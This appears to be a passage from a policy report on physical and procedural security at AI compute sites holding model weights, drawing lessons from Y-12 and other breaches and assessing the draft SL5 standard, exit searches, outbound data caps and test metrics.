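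Logs are the hardest of these to check, because a log that has stopped recording looks like one with nothing to report. One remedy is to have a tester open a harmless marked file at a random time and somebody else check that the entry appears and that an alert follows. This test is similar to the weekly walk through a sensor zone.

A working log is also useless if the site deletes it before anyone discovers the theft. The CIA learned of its theft about a year afterwards. A site that keeps its logs for 90 days would by then have deleted the relevant ones, so it needs to keep them for longer than a theft is likely to go unnoticed.

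Media records have to cover checkpoints as well as the finished model. The system saves these regularly during training so that the run can restart after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to them. A site that saves one every hour for 90 days has 2,160 copies to account for, unless it deletes older ones. Y-12's loose discs and Idaho's internet-facing applications, for which Roser had no inventory, suggest that people lose track of items well before there are thousands of them.

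Sites will need a stopgap for when exit screening breaks. If one guard has to search 300 people by hand at the end of a shift, at 30 seconds each, the last person leaves two and a half hours late. The guard will start waving people through long before that. Searching only the 20 people who have been in rooms that hold model weights takes ten minutes, which a site could keep up until the screening is repaired.

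### Landlord, tenant and guard company

At Y-12, NNSA had a contract with both the company that maintained the cameras and the company that supplied the guards. An AI developer may rent computing from a cloud company that leases the building from a landlord, who in turn hires a guard company. The developer would then have no contract with the guard company, even though it has the most to lose from a theft.

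Part of this chain is visible in Amsterdam, where Pure Data Centres is developing three towers for Microsoft, according to Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026). If Microsoft rented computing there to an AI developer, a request to repair a camera would have to pass through at least two companies before it reached someone who could fix it.

In colocation data centers, several companies rent racks in the same building. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Landlords rarely disclose who the other tenants are. A perimeter fence keeps out the public but not other tenants' staff, so each tenant's security depends on whom the others hire. Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models inches from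 a Chinese tenant's rack, but they give no example. A developer with a whole building to itself doesn't have this problem, though it may still share guards with the landlord's other tenants.

*Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises owners, operators, cloud providers and tenants to decide in advance who approves access, who escalates an incident and who preserves the evidence. The firm sells this kind of advice, but the list fits the earlier breaches well. At Metcalf nobody gave the police a way in, and at Y-12 the guards used mobile phones, so investigators did not have a full record.

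WilmerHale also recommends keeping the physical security network separate from the tenants' networks. This is sensible because an attacker who gets into one then can't easily reach the other. But the separation also makes it more likely that door alarms and computer alerts appear on different screens, so the site has to arrange for someone to see both.

No publicly known data center breach has been traced to this kind of split. The argument from Y-12 and Camp Bastion is an analogy, but a fairly strong one. It depends on contracts and chains of command, and very little on what the site stores.

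### Strangers with a reason to be there

Workers constantly swap servers in shared data centers, and Shah and Feldman say that these workers are often short-term local contractors. An unfamiliar person carrying a drive is therefore an ordinary sight, just as hammering before dawn was an ordinary sound at Y-12. According to American Security Project, no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Sites that open one building while crews are still constructing the next have even more unfamiliar people present.

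The best evidence of mistaken identity comes from thefts of shipments. Since June 2026, thieves have stolen more than $100 million worth of computing and related equipment in transit, according to an NBC investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. Some posed as legitimate shipping companies and collected the load. Escort cars and trackers did not always help.

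Those thieves wanted hardware to sell, and nobody has reported that one talked his way into a data hall. But the people who handed over the cargo made the same judgment that a loading dock guard makes, based on similar papers. Guards who check each driver with the carrier, using contact details they already have, rely less on how convincing the papers are.

Protesters are the better documented kind of intruder. On 6 November 2026, about 100 people got into the Amsterdam construction site, and some climbed a crane. European Pravda's *Протестующие в Амстердаме ворвались на строительную площадку дата-центра* (2026), which relays the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reports that police had already seized an angle grinder and climbing equipment from people on their way to the demonstration. NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026) reports that a member of the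 group behind the break-in said they wanted to stop the construction, and that the authorities later detained between 150 and 200 people.

Police also found items among some protesters' belongings that they suspected came from the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. If they were right, some of the protesters were also stealing, and nobody at the fence could have told which ones. The site held no models yet, so the loss can't have been serious. The builder should still check afterwards whether anyone has left or altered something, because the future tenant will trust the building.

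In August 2025, members of the same group also reached a working site, climbing onto the roof of a Microsoft data center near Middenmeer in the Netherlands, according to Common Dreams' *Protesters Target Dutch Microsoft Data Center for 'Genocidal Collaboration' With IDF* (2025). Other intruders mean harm. In April 2026, a man carrying a jug of kerosene and a lighter tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). The drone strikes that hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 are a different kind of threat, which gate guards cannot stop.

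None of these people is known to have wanted data, so guards at AI compute sites are likely to get used to intruders with banners, as EDF's gendarmes did. The French response suits these sites well. Guards stay at the data halls no matter who has come over the fence, and the site stops moving any drives until someone has cleared the grounds, since delaying a delivery by an hour does little harm.

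After a breach, staff at a site that holds physical stock can count it, but staff at an AI compute site have to check its logs and drives. If the logs have gaps, they can't be sure that everyone who looked like a protester was one.

### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) covers guards, doors and data limits together. It is meant to protect against state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The nonprofit task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, although according to the document, being listed as a contributor isn't an endorsement.

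The protected systems sit in "Red Zones", windowless rooms with no wireless devices. Only people with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort, and someone must log what they do. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following a badge holder in.

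Escorting every visitor would deal with most of the mistakes at Joint Base Andrews, but it would take many staff hours. If a site has 40 two-hour repair visits a day and each visitor has one escort, the escorts work 80 hours a day, or ten eight-hour shifts. They also spend those shifts watching harmless repairs, and people doing that kind of work stop noticing rare events.

The escort rule could also slow the response. A guard without the highest clearance needs an escort to enter a Red Zone, even when responding to an alarm, and at night there may not be one nearby. The draft doesn't set out an exception for emergencies, though the government rules it builds on may. The simplest solution is to give the response team the highest clearance.

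#### Five minutes or fifteen

Thiergart and colleagues take their alarm response times from American rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. Guards must respond within five minutes if the material is left in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers whenever the room is empty. Servers can't run while locked in such containers, so the five-minute limit seems the natural one for a data hall.

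At 3 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy 0.9 terabytes in five minutes and 2.7 in fifteen. Even the stricter five-minute limit would therefore leave time to copy most of an unprotected one-terabyte file. The draft relies instead on chips that decrypt the data only internally, so that someone at the rack finds only encrypted files. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current chips fall short of this.

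Local police may also be part of the response. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an October 2026 Police1 column, asks who can authorize emergency access and warns that an officer shouldn't first learn of the site's importance at the gate. This is a former officer's opinion, but the police at Metcalf were in that position when they found a locked fence and drove away.

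#### The limit on outbound data

The weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections where hardware caps outbound data. The cap is meant to hold even if nobody notices the attacker, whereas nearly all the other measures here need an alert person. It only works if the model is much larger than what the enclave has to send out. That seems realistic for text, since a cap of one megabyte a second would allow roughly 170,000 words of plain English every second but be far too slow for stealing a large model quickly. The draft doesn't specify the limit.

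Data too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, so a person leaving with a drive full of weights may be stealing them or may be doing what the standard requires. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of training spread over several sites that exchange drives every day. Each site would have about 3,650 authorized departures in ten years. If one theft occurs in that time, a guard who trusts every courier is right 99.97% of the time.

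Guards need a list of approved drives because they can't tell by looking at a courier whether a drive is allowed to leave. The list should give each drive's serial number, the names of its two couriers and the time of the transfer, and the destination has to confirm that the same drive arrived. Guards can use the list to catch an extra drive but not an extra file on an approved one, so two people should also approve the files copied onto each drive. The couriers should not have the encryption key.

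#### Missing pieces

The interlocking doors check the identity of people leaving but not what they are carrying, and the draft doesn't include exit searches. This may be because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, whereas a site can set up a search table in an afternoon. A fuller version could add exit searches.

A more serious weakness is that the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions. The passing marks that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave itself and the contractors' self-assessments at Y-12 are good evidence against self-certification, and there is no sign that managers of AI compute sites would be stricter with themselves.

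### Stopping someone at the exit

Containment at the gate works only if nothing has already left over the network and the guards find the device:

$$P_C = P_N \times P_F$$

Here $P_N$ is the probability that no copy has gone out by network, and $P_F$ is the probability that the search finds the drive or card. If $P_N$ is 90% and $P_F$ is 30%, guards contain 27% of thefts. Raising $P_N$ to 99% increases this to only about 30%, while doubling $P_F$ to 60% increases it to 54%.

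Memory cards are tiny, and more thorough searches are unpleasant for everyone. It may be easier to stop people from copying data to a card by removing or locking the ports on machines that can read the model weights. A thief would then have to take a server drive, which is larger and leaves an empty slot.

The guards' travel time matters less at an AI compute site than it did at the Louvre. If the thief has already sent the file out, stopping him sooner won't get it back, and if he hasn't, the doors can hold him until the guards arrive.

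### Other standards and designs

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train the most advanced models, and concluded that none of the standards was designed for such sites. A site could fully comply with an ordinary standard and still have no rule for protecting model checkpoints. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing catalog, which is how Thiergart and colleagues built their draft.

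*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the computing environment and leaves the fence, the building and the staff to a related initiative. Splitting the work is reasonable for people writing standards, but it leaves no obvious place for the most useful rules for an AI compute site. Those rules would connect the two parts, for instance by sending a door alarm to whoever is watching the servers.

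RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more radical design for sites that only run finished models. It relies on one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), slides from a related engineering exercise, Comer and Young chose minimal on-site staff, restricted deliveries and no networking, and were willing to accept the delays this would cause.

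A site like that eliminates several of these patterns. If it has four visits a day instead of a busier site's 40, it needs one escort shift instead of ten, and an unexpected technician stands out. With fixed software, fewer people have a reason to visit. RAND says such a site can be built today with proven technology, but it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so the complete system is still unproven. It also acknowledges that the restrictions limit general use. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly train a model there.

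Companies' public statements are of little help in judging their security. After the Amsterdam break-in, Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone illegal or dangerous acts. Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference, a way of running a model so that the machine's operators can't read the data. The paper lists restricted operator access among the guarantees a provider should give. An outsider can't learn from either company's statement how long a broken camera goes unrepaired or whether anyone searches staff as they leave.

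Outside estimates are informed but rough. Thiergart (2025) guessed in a May talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and noted that none of them say so publicly. In its later work on research ideas, RAND thought that most leading developers might already follow the practices it recommends at the lower levels. Thiergart's estimate is now well over a year old.

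### Does the perimeter matter less here?

Fences and guards are arguably a secondary concern at AI compute sites. A remote attacker can try repeatedly from a country that won't extradite him, while someone who climbs a fence risks arrest on the first attempt. The intruders at Idaho National Laboratory broke in remotely. American Security Project also cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as those by outsiders, and insiders have badges that get them past fences and guards. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart gave the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents.

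The survey figure is weaker evidence about model theft than it appears, because it counts breaches of data centers in general, which can involve careless technicians rather than spies. It also supports better security at exits. An employee carrying out a drive has to leave through the same doors as everyone else, so the more likely insiders are to be responsible, the more useful exit searches are compared with a higher fence.

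Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to get around its network defenses. Shah and Feldman argue that planting a device or swapping a component takes less effort than a complicated hack, even for a sophisticated state. Their argument is plausible, but they don't cite a case of model weights being stolen this way. The technical evidence is stronger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that current methods of isolating data on a chip were not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Thiergart and colleagues add that the threat models behind commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks.

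Both sides can be right about different sites. Suppose a company faces 100 serious attempts at theft, of which 80 come over the network, 15 from insiders and five from physical break-ins, and each has a 10% chance of success. Break-ins then account for 5% of thefts, and money spent on guards would do more good elsewhere. Now suppose the company cuts the success rate of network attacks to 0.5%. Total thefts fall from ten to 2.4, of which insiders account for 63% and break-ins for 21%, although the number of successful break-ins has not changed.

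The real share would be even higher, because attackers who can't get in over the network will try something else. Physical security is therefore a poor first investment for a company with ordinary network defenses, but a company needs it to reach SL5. Fences and guards take years to plan and put in place, so a company that waits until its network is secure will start on them late.

### What a site could measure

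Many of the faults at Y-12 were measurable before the break-in, but the people in charge had no figures or had the wrong ones. Four measures would cover most of the patterns that carry over:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repair time | The longest waits as well as the average, including scanners and logs | The clock starts only when someone notices the fault |
| Alarms per zone | Daily counts, by cause | A dead sensor produces no alarms |
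| Time to challenge a stranger | How long a tester without a badge walks around | An average leaves out testers whom nobody challenged |
| Marked drives | How many get past the exit | Large drives are easier to find than small cards |

The third measure can mislead if the site reports it as an average, because the average excludes testers who were never challenged. If staff challenge six testers in ten after an average of four minutes and never challenge the other four, the site would report four minutes even though 40% of testers could have stayed all day. The site should instead report the share of testers challenged within a set time, such as five minutes.

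For the fourth, a tester tries to leave with a registered drive filled with random data, and later with a memory card. If the search finds the device in all ten of ten attempts, the site can be 95% confident only that it finds at least 74% of such devices. Weekly tests give a much better estimate after a year, and they give the guards a reason to keep looking.

The same idea works on the network, with a harmless file in place of the drive. The catalog behind the SL5 draft calls for tests of whether data can get out, but lets each organization decide how often to run them. The people who run these tests should not report to the managers whose sites they are testing. They also should not send those managers the schedule to check for accuracy, which is how the test and its answers ended up in a patrol car at Y-12.
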